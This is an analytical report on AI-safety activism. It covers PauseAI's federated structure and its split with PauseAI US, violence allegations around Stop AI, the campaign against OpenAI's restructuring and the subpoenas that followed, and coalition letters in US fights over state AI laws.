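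Volunteers sign up on the website or on Discord, a chat platform where PauseAI does most of its coordination. An experienced volunteer then calls them and asks them to join a local group, start one, or work on a team with a specific task. PauseAI can grow with little money because a new group needs no staff or office.

PauseAI's legal bodies came later, and two of its branches were registered before the international organisation. Supporters registered a British company in December 2023 and a Californian nonprofit in January 2024. The Dutch foundation behind the international organisation dates from 13 February 2024, according to PauseAI's *Legal Information*.

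In March 2026 PauseAI Global, PauseAI's international organisation, issued a charter that describes the movement as a federation (PauseAI Global, 2026). Under the charter, a local group can be informal, but it needs approval from a national leader or the international organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. A chapter must show that it can run sustained campaigns and keep a core team. It gets more help than a local group and carries more responsibility for the movement's reputation. Chapters run their own work, but PauseAI Global can withdraw their right to use the name.

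These controls apply to groups. Screening individuals is harder, especially when a movement grows quickly. In mid-2026 about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. A half-hour call with each would take 100 hours a month, which a part-time organiser could manage. In September, according to Foot, stories about rogue AI agents and warnings of human extinction brought tens of thousands of sign-ups to PauseAI UK within days. Half-hour calls with 20,000 people would take one person about six years of full-time work. Most probably wanted only to add their names, but the organisers had no quick way to tell who would come to a meeting or what they would do there.

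### Two organisations, one name

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who previously worked on wild animal welfare, founded and runs PauseAI US. She explains in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that PauseAI is the name of the whole movement and that her organisation is a separate legal entity within it. It is separate because it lobbies, and American law has its own rules on lobbying by nonprofits. The staff of PauseAI US expected the international body to act as an incubator for national organisations, which would then run most of the programmes. PauseAI US recruits its local group leaders by application and looks for people who already know something about AI governance.

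PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate legal bodies, but the public sees one name. Around the start of September 2026, PauseAI's chief executive told volunteers by email that the organisation "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The main reason he gave was that the American leaders attacked people's character, which PauseAI considered contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. PauseAI was willing to condemn what people at AI companies did, but wanted to leave them room to change their minds.

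A volunteer posted the email on the forum LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, and a long argument followed. Critics of Elmore brought up a blog post in which she imagined AI developers facing trials like those at Nuremberg. Her defenders replied that asking for a trial is the opposite of asking for violence. Several people who disliked her style still thought PauseAI's rule absurd, since people judge character by actions and need to do so to know whom to trust. According to one commenter's summary, Elmore argues that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, and that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, thought her bluntness also made it easier for others to speak plainly.

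Yudkowsky did not endorse all of PauseAI's reasoning, but wrote that in its place he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change its name to do so. That seems the better argument for the split. PauseAI did not need a theory of character attacks to justify it, because it was already losing members to confusion with PauseAI US. One commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed PauseAI endorsed Elmore's approach. The announcement could not fully solve this, since PauseAI US kept the name. The volunteer who posted the email found the situation "really confusing".

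### Breaking the law without violence

PauseAI's members sign a code of conduct, and its leaders insist that campaigners be lawful as well as peaceful. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, agreed to be peaceful but wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They founded Stop AI in 2024.

Reichstadter had long protested this way. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion. With Stop AI, he and Kirchner focused on OpenAI, though Reichstadter also went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. After one arrest a judge barred him from OpenAI's premises, and in early December 2025 he went to jail in San Francisco for allegedly violating the order. A month earlier, a member of Stop AI's defence team had walked on stage during a public talk and handed Sam Altman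 a subpoena.

These tactics brought a small group national headlines, but they required trust that members would remain nonviolent. According to Goldman, Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute in which he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of Stop AI's leaders. In November 2025, callers told the police that Kirchner was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. No court had tried the allegations against him.

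That April, someone tried to firebomb Altman's house. Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, was accused of the attack. He also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. This case, too, had not reached a verdict when Goldman reported it.

Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had been active on PauseAI's Discord server. He had joined two years earlier and posted 34 messages. One of them, from December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence. Stop AI said he had also joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting there after being told firmly that it would.

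### Who counts as a member

Both groups condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. PauseAI's statement after the attacks, *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, calls such violence morally wrong and offers lawful, democratic campaigning as the alternative for people who feel desperate. Elmore added that Moreno-Gama had posted on the global server, which is separate from her organisation's channels, and had taken no other steps to join. Stop AI said that it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its present leaders were committed to nonviolence.

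The denials are believable but hard for an outsider to check. A formal coalition can produce a list of members, while PauseAI does most of its organising on a server that anyone can join. In 2024 PauseAI reported an average of 100 messages a day there. At that rate, about 73,000 messages appeared in the two years Moreno-Gama was on the server, and he wrote fewer than one in 2,000 of them. It is unreasonable to expect volunteer moderators to have picked out an ambiguous sentence among so many, though it is easy to see why a reporter found the link newsworthy.

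Stop AI's rule against talk of violence stopped the talk, as intended, but it also meant that the group heard nothing more from someone who had just given it a reason to worry. Expulsion has a similar limit. When Elmore removed Kirchner and Reichstadter, PauseAI US was no longer responsible for them, but they were free to start Stop AI, which had a similar name and cause. Stop AI's troubles then affected PauseAI anyway, and Fortune covered the two organisations in a single article.

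Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks the groups carry some responsibility even if their rules are clear. She told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology, and said that ignoring people's worries can push a few of them to extremes. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Two cases cannot settle whether such groups produce more violence than they prevent, and nobody counts the people who might have turned violent but went to a meeting instead.

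Freeman argued that groups without formal structure still have leaders, whom nobody chose. PauseAI and Stop AI could also end up represented in the news by strangers whom neither group had chosen. Similar names make this worse. In March 2026 Stop AI took part in a protest called "Stop the AI Race", and in October activists outside OpenAI joined a nationwide protest under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", as KQED reported in *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). One commenter on LessWrong asked whether any website listed all the groups that want to pause, stop or slow AI.

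### One demand or many

An open movement also has to decide which grievances to welcome. PauseAI US has described itself as a coalition of people who want a pause for whatever reason. They include artists angry about copyright and members of SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, who want control over digital copies of themselves. Other campaigners go further and hold marches where a pause is one of several demands or not a demand at all.

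Pull The Plug, a British group, organised a similarly broad march with the climate campaigners Extinction Rebellion on 5 December 2026, inviting any organisation worried about AI's effects. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed complaints including surveillance, copyright, misinformation and the environmental damage from data centres, and let supporters choose to march with climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. The invitation did not mention extinction, though some marchers carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us".

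The case for such marches rests on how many people join them. In February 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support to act. A politician in her position cares much more about how many voters want a halt than about why they want it. An illustrator and a safety researcher can both ask for one, for different reasons. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter feared that making extinction the test of who belongs would alienate people who worry about jobs, surveillance or concentrated power and could be "powerful allies towards a pause". Similarly, readers of Transformer, a newsletter on AI, wrote from experience that newcomers who do not share the belief in coming doom feel ostracised inside AI safety organisations, which then lose the people who could explain the issue to everyone else.

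Another Transformer reader argued that a broad march would turn the cause into one piece of a "lefty-activist omnicause", and that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing American administration. The reader cited Senator Mike Lee's plan to sell public land, where opposition from Donald Trump's own supporters had been crucial, and credited the psychologist Geoffrey Miller with making the same case more eloquently. Someone else objected that unemployment is not a safety problem, and that a movement against extinction has no reason to give the unemployed a special place.

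Some safety advocates have a deeper objection to coalitions. Coalitions can help pass policies that are already within reach, but the policies these advocates think would help are drastic, such as limits on how many advanced chips a private person may own, or a treaty with China to stop frontier development. They think politicians will accept such policies only if they understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human, and that every speech about electricity bills takes attention away from this harder point. They also worry that allies with other motives might settle early, as musicians might after winning a licensing deal.

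Turnout so far offers the broad side less support than one might expect.

| Protest | Scope | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK at Google DeepMind, London, 2023 | AI safety | 2 |
| PauseAI at Google DeepMind, London, June 2025 | AI safety | A few dozen |
| PauseAI with groups concerned about present harm, London, February 2026 | Broad | About 300 |
| PauseAI rally, 21 November 2026 | AI safety | About 1,000 |
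| March Against the Machines, London, 5 December 2026 | Broad | Hundreds |

The last two figures come from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), and the February figure is PauseAI's own. The rally with a single demand drew more people than the broad march two weeks later. But PauseAI had just gained tens of thousands of supporters from a wave of frightening news, so its turnout was, if anything, modest. If 20,000 had signed up, at most one in twenty came. Extinction Rebellion's reputation for disruption may have kept some people away from the December march. Two events cannot show which kind of protest draws more people, but they suggest that an open invitation alone does not ensure a large turnout.

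As a compromise, PauseAI's chapters ran a 2026 campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used fear of unemployment to start a conversation about worse dangers without changing the group's demand. This keeps the message clear but gives a trade union little say over what it is marching for, so the approach is better suited to recruiting individuals than to winning organisations as allies.

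### Trust, warnings and staying power

Personal trust in these networks has sometimes survived a quarrel. Elmore reportedly said after an early protest that she would not work with Shapira again, but they reconciled and she later appeared on his show. Trust between the organisations has been less durable. PauseAI and PauseAI US split publicly over their dispute, and an earlier split led to Stop AI's founding. The three organisations had no agreed way to settle disagreements with one another over tactics.

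News and advice spread easily through an open server, and the leaders of PauseAI's national groups also meet regularly. Sensitive warnings are harder to share. PauseAI had Moreno-Gama's messages, and he had asked Stop AI about violence some months before the attack. It is not known whether either group told the other. Knowing about that question might have changed how a moderator read his remark about midnight.

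The networks have been good at coordinating actions that supporters can take separately. PauseAI coordinated twelve national groups in a campaign around the AI summit in India in early 2026, and it endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that March. PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. No legislator has yet tried to split the networks by offering part of what they want, so it is unclear whether they would stay united.

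PauseAI has lasted three and a half years and replaced its founder as leader, and Stop AI has survived the loss of both of its founders. Funding is the weaker point. In June 2026 PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October, yet in November it held what it called its largest rally to date. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups are badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and that lack of money makes them timid. Gates founded one such group and so is not neutral, but PauseAI's accounts fit the description. Volunteers can keep a network like this going through a bad year, but it is less clear that they could train and supervise tens of thousands of newcomers before more frightening news brings in others.

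## The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

PauseAI wants companies such as OpenAI to stop building more powerful systems. From late 2024, other campaigners pursued the narrower aim of keeping OpenAI under the control of the nonprofit that had founded it. Some formed a coalition, some wrote an open letter and some worked through their own small organisations. All opposed the same plan, and most appealed to the same two officials, so their ways of organising can be compared more closely than those in most campaigns.

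OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it set up a commercial subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and profits above a cap would go to the nonprofit instead of investors. In December 2024 the company announced that the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and spend its money on health care, education and science.

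State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so Kathleen Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California could each go to court to stop the restructuring. Campaigners had only two officials to persuade, and both had a legal duty to consider the question.

### A coalition, a letter and two tiny nonprofits

Foundations started the coalition. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta dated 29 January, has 27 signatories. Fred Blackwell, who runs the foundation, and Orson Aguilar of the nonprofit LatinoProsperity signed first. About a dozen of the others lead foundations or funds, and the rest work on issues such as housing, schools and civil rights.

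Their precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved most of its managed care business into a for-profit subsidiary in 1993. Under pressure from the state, it gave stock and cash worth over $3 billion to two new foundations. The head of one of them, the California Endowment, signed the letter to Bonta, as did the head of the California Wellness Foundation, which another insurer had to create when it became a for-profit company. Both knew from their institutions' history what an attorney general could extract. A sceptic might add that this history also made a large new foundation the remedy most familiar to them.

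The signatories asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI and to block the restructuring until an independent valuation and independent governance protected the charity's assets. On 9 April the coalition, which by then had about 60 members, including labour groups, filed a formal petition. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) notes that the petition would oblige Bonta's office to respond. OpenAI replied to Bonta in May. In the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers wrote that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

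The coalition adopted the name EyesOnOpenAI that summer. Its finances are harder to trace than its membership. Encode (2025), the youth-led advocacy group, describes it as associated with the San Francisco Foundation, while Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, lists the nonprofit TechEquity as its parent. Heath reports in *The quest to keep OpenAI honest* that TechEquity's head, Catherine Bracy, helps Aguilar run it. This arrangement resembles what Provan and Kenis call a lead organisation. The coalition's members include foundations that could pay for the work.

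The open letter needed much less money. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) appeared in April, two weeks after the petition. Its drafters included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, Nathan Calvin of Encode, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Ten of the 37 signatories had worked at OpenAI and three had won Nobel prizes. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who had rejected the pause letter in 2023, signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The subject probably made it easier for them to sign together, because the request is based on charity law and the letter mentions the risk of extinction mainly to show that OpenAI's own leaders had acknowledged it.

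The signatories asked both attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI and to stop the planned restructuring so that the nonprofit would keep control. They thought no price could make up for losing that control. They asked readers to imagine a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

Fortune contrasted this with the coalition's focus on fair market value. The difference mattered because a large enough payment to the nonprofit might have satisfied some coalition members but none of the letter's drafters. The two positions were closer than the contrast suggested, though, since the coalition had also asked for governance independent of profit.

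Encode and The Midas Project also campaigned under their own names. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, and it had three full-time employees in 2025. It filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. It has received money from the Future of Life Institute, according to a newsletter reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. The Midas Project, a watchdog, had an annual income below $75,000 and one employee, its founder Tyler Johnston. It worked with another group to compile *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history. It aimed its work mostly at the public and OpenAI.

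As lead authors, The Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI published a joint letter on 4 August 2025 that asked OpenAI seven questions about its plans. Asking for information suited allies who wanted different remedies, because they didn't have to agree on what should follow from the answers.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI made an early concession on 5 May, when it announced that the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, after Bonta and Jennings had agreed not to object in return for 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with what came before.

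| | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Final terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the mission comes first | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Full management control | None beyond a shareholder's rights | Can halt a model's release, and alone appoints the company's directors |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |
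| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer project near AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the certificate of incorporation |

The authors called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to the mission. Their doubts were mostly about the people in charge. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the company's directors largely control their own appointment and dismissal. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in a year. The nonprofit's warrant pays out only if the company's shares rise tenfold within 15 years, which gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed.

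The growth of the nonprofit's stake from $30 billion to $130 billion also overstates what the campaign and the attorneys general won, because OpenAI became more valuable in the meantime. At its October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, a 26% stake would have been worth about $41 billion.

It is uncertain how much of this the campaigners caused. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) credits the coalition with helping push Bonta to investigate. But The Markup (2025) reported that his office had asked OpenAI to answer a letter by 8 January, three weeks before the coalition first wrote, and in its letter the coalition thanked him for his "current investigation". There is slightly better evidence that the open letter had an effect. Its signatories had asked OpenAI to keep its promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead, and the attorneys general required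 the company to adopt the charter that contains this promise. A Delaware official called the charter a key concession. But Jennings's staff could have found the promise on their own, and Musk's lawsuit was also putting pressure on the company at the time.

### Seven subpoenas

In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) accused him of making a "fake takeover bid" to disrupt the company. The judge allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire it, and from the summer of 2025 its lawyers used that ruling to subpoena nonprofits outside the lawsuit, legally demanding their records.

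Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that by 20 October at least seven organisations had said they received subpoenas. They were the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, The Midas Project, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Among them were the coalition's lead organisation, two of the letter's drafting organisations and both of the small groups. Calvin, Johnston and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, also received personal subpoenas. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's as he sat down to dinner with his wife.

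Many of the demands went far beyond Musk. OpenAI asked The Midas Project for the names of everyone who had ever funded it, when and how much they gave, and every document it held about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. OpenAI asked the San Francisco Foundation about Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta, and made a similar demand for everything on OpenAI's structure. It also sought all of Encode's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that OpenAI wanted changed. It reportedly asked Whitmer's organisation about two other state bills, one of which might have barred the restructuring.

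Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with parties with a commercial interest against OpenAI. He pointed to Encode's brief in support of Musk and to funding that it had not "fully disclosed". He said the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have Musk's backing. According to The Decoder, he added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that OpenAI was not separately suing Encode.

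OpenAI's requests were partly fair. Musk was an early donor to the Future of Life Institute and is one of its advisers, so a chain of grants connected him to Encode, though the link was weak and old. The coalition's first letter had also called the legal argument in Musk's lawsuit persuasive. But OpenAI did not need every message about a state law to ask about Musk's money. The law professor James Grimmelmann told Field it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant. OpenAI also had an easier source, since Musk was a party to the case. In another lawsuit about Musk, people outside the case asked a court to cancel subpoenas, arguing that the parties could better supply the information, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware.

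The recipients mostly refused. Encode formally replied that it would not hand over anything because Musk did not fund it. "They have not said anything since," Calvin said in October (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Lawyers told Johnston that he did not have to produce everything, and he had avoided doing so when Field spoke to him. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said its staff had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that they had no relationship with Musk.

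In August 2025 a judge said the court was reconsidering its permission after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain through it. No later order enforcing or cancelling these subpoenas is publicly known. Musk's case had reached trial by May 2026, and campaigners used evidence from it. EyesOnOpenAI cited text messages between Sam Altman and Microsoft executives when it asked Bonta to reopen his agreement.

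### Who holds the messages

A subpoena covers whatever records the recipient has, including messages others sent in confidence. In a loose network, the records are scattered among the groups. In the earlier example of 20 groups that each keep in touch with every other, a subpoena to one group covers its 19 links out of 190. Subpoenas to seven groups cover 112 links, or 59%, because the groups at both ends of a link have copies of the messages. If the groups share one chat, a single subpoena can cover all of it.

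In a coalition that communicates through a hub, a subpoena to the hub reaches its communications with every member, while one to an ordinary member reaches only that member's. That is presumably why OpenAI subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation. Bell called the demand "a fishing expedition" to find out what the foundation was planning. A hub can also protect its members better, since its staff can decide what to write down and one lawyer can respond for everyone.

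In American law, a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice are privileged, and showing them to an outsider normally ends the privilege. A common-interest agreement lets groups with a shared legal aim show each other such material without losing protection. Campaigners sometimes hope these agreements will keep their messages private, but the agreements cover only material that was already privileged. A note from Encode's lawyer to Whitmer about a joint filing might qualify, but two campaigners' messages about which senator to call would not. Federal courts in California also require the groups to be pursuing a joint legal strategy, not just the same outcome. None of the recipients is known to have relied on such an agreement.

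Constitutional law gives advocacy groups some further protection. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers California shielded private messages about strategy among a campaign's core group. A coalition with a steering committee could probably show who belongs to its core group more easily than a loose network could, though in either case someone has to pay a lawyer to make the argument.

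The seven recipients differed widely in their ability to pay legal costs. The San Francisco Foundation is a large institution. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 bill would have taken more than a quarter of The Midas Project's annual income. Grimmelmann observed that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. None of the groups has described a joint defence fund, which a coalition could have set up cheaply before anyone needed it.

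### Damage done and damage feared

After the subpoena, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He held back much of what he knew about the demand for SB 53 messages until the governor had signed the law at the end of September, because he did not want the debate to turn into a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. Bell complained of the same distraction once the story broke.

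OpenAI also drew criticism from within. When Calvin published his account, Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", although he thought that saying so might endanger his career, as Goldman reported.

The subpoenas raised fears that people would stop talking to campaigners. *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and Johnston's records included private details of people who had signed the joint letter. Grimmelmann expected the requests to have a chilling effect. Nobody has shown that a source went silent or a partner left, though there would be no record of a former employee deciding not to return a call. The public evidence suggests that cooperation continued. Calvin and Whitmer, whose organisations had both received subpoenas, signed the November statement on the final terms together, and EyesOnOpenAI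 still counted more than 60 member groups in May 2026. However, this evidence covers only people who stayed in public view, and they had the most reason to do so.

Money may divide the campaigners more than the subpoenas did, because groups that criticise OpenAI may also apply to it for grants. OpenAI promised $50 million to nonprofits in September 2025, and its foundation now holds shares worth more than most of the coalition's members will ever have. In January 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy found nonprofit leaders uneasy about the foundation, which shares all but one of its directors with the company, has subpoenaed its critics, and has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year.

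### Four questions about one campaign

The campaign's participants kept trusting each other despite having little history together. Foundations that work on housing and health joined AI safety lawyers in August 2025, and the lawyers publicly thanked the coalition in November. The lawyers were relatively satisfied with the final terms while the coalition still objected, but they did not attack each other over the disagreement.

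The campaigners shared information well in public, through reports, joint questions and published comparisons of OpenAI's promises. The subpoenas led to more sharing, as Johnston learned from other recipients how to respond. But an opponent could easily demand the campaigners' private messages, and neither the loose networks nor the formal coalitions had prepared for that.

The campaign was better at joint action than most. On 5 May, OpenAI announced a new plan that offered each group part of what it wanted, but both kept campaigning. In its update that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) said the plan "might be a step in the right direction" and asked for details. Three months later, the coalition joined Not For Private Gain in demanding answers. Once the attorneys general had settled, the groups no longer shared a demand and went back to separate ones.

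The coalition has kept up its campaign better than the people behind the letter. In November 2025 they listed five signs by which to judge OpenAI over the following year, which a handful of people can do without an organisation. EyesOnOpenAI was still pressing Bonta in 2026. It asked him for an independent valuation before OpenAI sells shares to the public. It also wanted him to examine a contract with the chip company Cerebras, Lia Russell reported in The Sacramento Bee (*OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*). In October 2025 the coalition's members were denied much of what they had asked for, which has given them a reason to continue.

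## Sign-on letters in the fight over US AI law

Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed for its messages about a California bill, has taken part in almost every American fight over AI law since 2024, but rarely through a formal coalition. Usually one organisation drafts a letter to Congress, dozens of groups sign it, and they all return to their own work until someone circulates another. Each letter has a dated public list of signatories, so outsiders can check which organisations sign repeatedly.

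### Two California bills and one governor

In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, meaning they help write it and campaign for it. Three organisations sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Two came from the AI safety movement, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the extinction statement). The third, Economic Security California Action, belongs to a national group better known for promoting guaranteed incomes and opposing monopolies.

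The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and the National Organization for Women supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress.

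In August 2024 Wiener narrowed the bill to meet objections, many of them from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used and ignored smaller ones that could be just as dangerous. Wiener's amendments had not addressed that objection.

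Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much less demanding. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns, but not to hire auditors or prove that they can shut a model down. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, and the Secure AI Project, a newer safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Anthropic endorsed it outright. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, cites the signing date in a letter defending such state laws.

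Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. The two bills had the same author and shared two of their three sponsors, so the coalition can't explain much of the difference. The text had changed, and a panel of experts that Newsom appointed after the veto had recommended transparency rules of the kind SB 53 contains.

The weaker law, SB 53, has not stopped stronger ones, though a safety campaigner might fairly complain that the compromise gave up too much. Senator Scott Wiener's office counts SB 53 as the country's first AI safety law, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies and for "kill switches" (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). These measures closely resemble the duties he had vetoed.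 Rogue AI agents had been in the news all that summer, which probably did more to change his mind than SB 53 did.

### The ban on state laws

Congress can override state law, a power lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, led the opposition. The opposition letter, preserved as the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), has 141 signatories, including nurses, actors, teachers and Greenpeace. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, signed from the safety side.

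The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, also signed the letter. Two years earlier she had refused to join the signatories of the pause letter, and neither side had since changed its mind about the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories of the new letter acknowledged that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the budget bill, but they agreed on this one. They listed possible harms ranging from biased hiring software to help with biological weapons, so the list included each group's concerns.

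Parents' groups made a separate appeal two days later. Common Sense Media (2025), which advises families on children's media, reports that it, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led 77 organisations in the appeal.

In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn tried to split the opposition. Their revised clause would have lasted five years instead of ten and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of artists' voices and likenesses. The music industry had won a law protecting artists in Blackburn's state, Tennessee. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On 30 June, more than 130 organisations, led by Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI, rejected the offer. They argued that the exemption was nearly worthless because states had written these laws specifically to deal with AI, so the laws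 burdened it by design.

The organisations that turned the offer down included anti-trafficking charities and Christian groups, which had the most to gain from an exemption for children, as well as Greenpeace, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the Future of Life Institute. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise and backed the amendment to remove the clause. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition to the clause was smaller than that count, because Cruz voted to remove it once he saw it would fail. The refusal of 30 June is more informative than the vote, because groups with very different politics stayed united when some of them could have settled.

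### Three more attempts

House Republican leaders tried to revive the ban that autumn by putting it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 18 November President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) reports that the group sent Congress a letter with more than 250 signatories the next day. Congress published the defence bill in December without the ban.

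The same month, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needed Congress. It promised that any federal override would protect children and respect copyright, according to Rocco in *ARI President Brad Carson Details How White House AI Framework Fails Kids*. The promise was another offer to the allies Cruz and Blackburn had failed to win.

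Supporters of a ban organised too. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity, a conservative free-market group, led a letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Its signatories wanted a temporary federal override while Congress worked out a national framework.

The most skilful attempt to restrict state AI laws came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In return, the sponsors offered measures safety groups had long wanted, including transparency from the largest developers and federal rules on audits. Cruz and Blackburn had tried to win over parents and musicians with concessions, while this bill was better designed to appeal to safety groups.

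Demand Progress organised a letter with 138 signatories, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill would bar states from regulating AI development but still let them regulate how companies deploy AI. The signatories argued that nearly any rule about an AI system's behaviour could fall under the ban. If a state forbade chatbots to explain how to make a biological weapon, for example, a company could reliably obey only by training the model differently, and training is part of development. A state with a small legal budget might give up before a court had decided. The signatories thought Congress should pass the useful parts of the bill separately, and they called the rest "wrapping".

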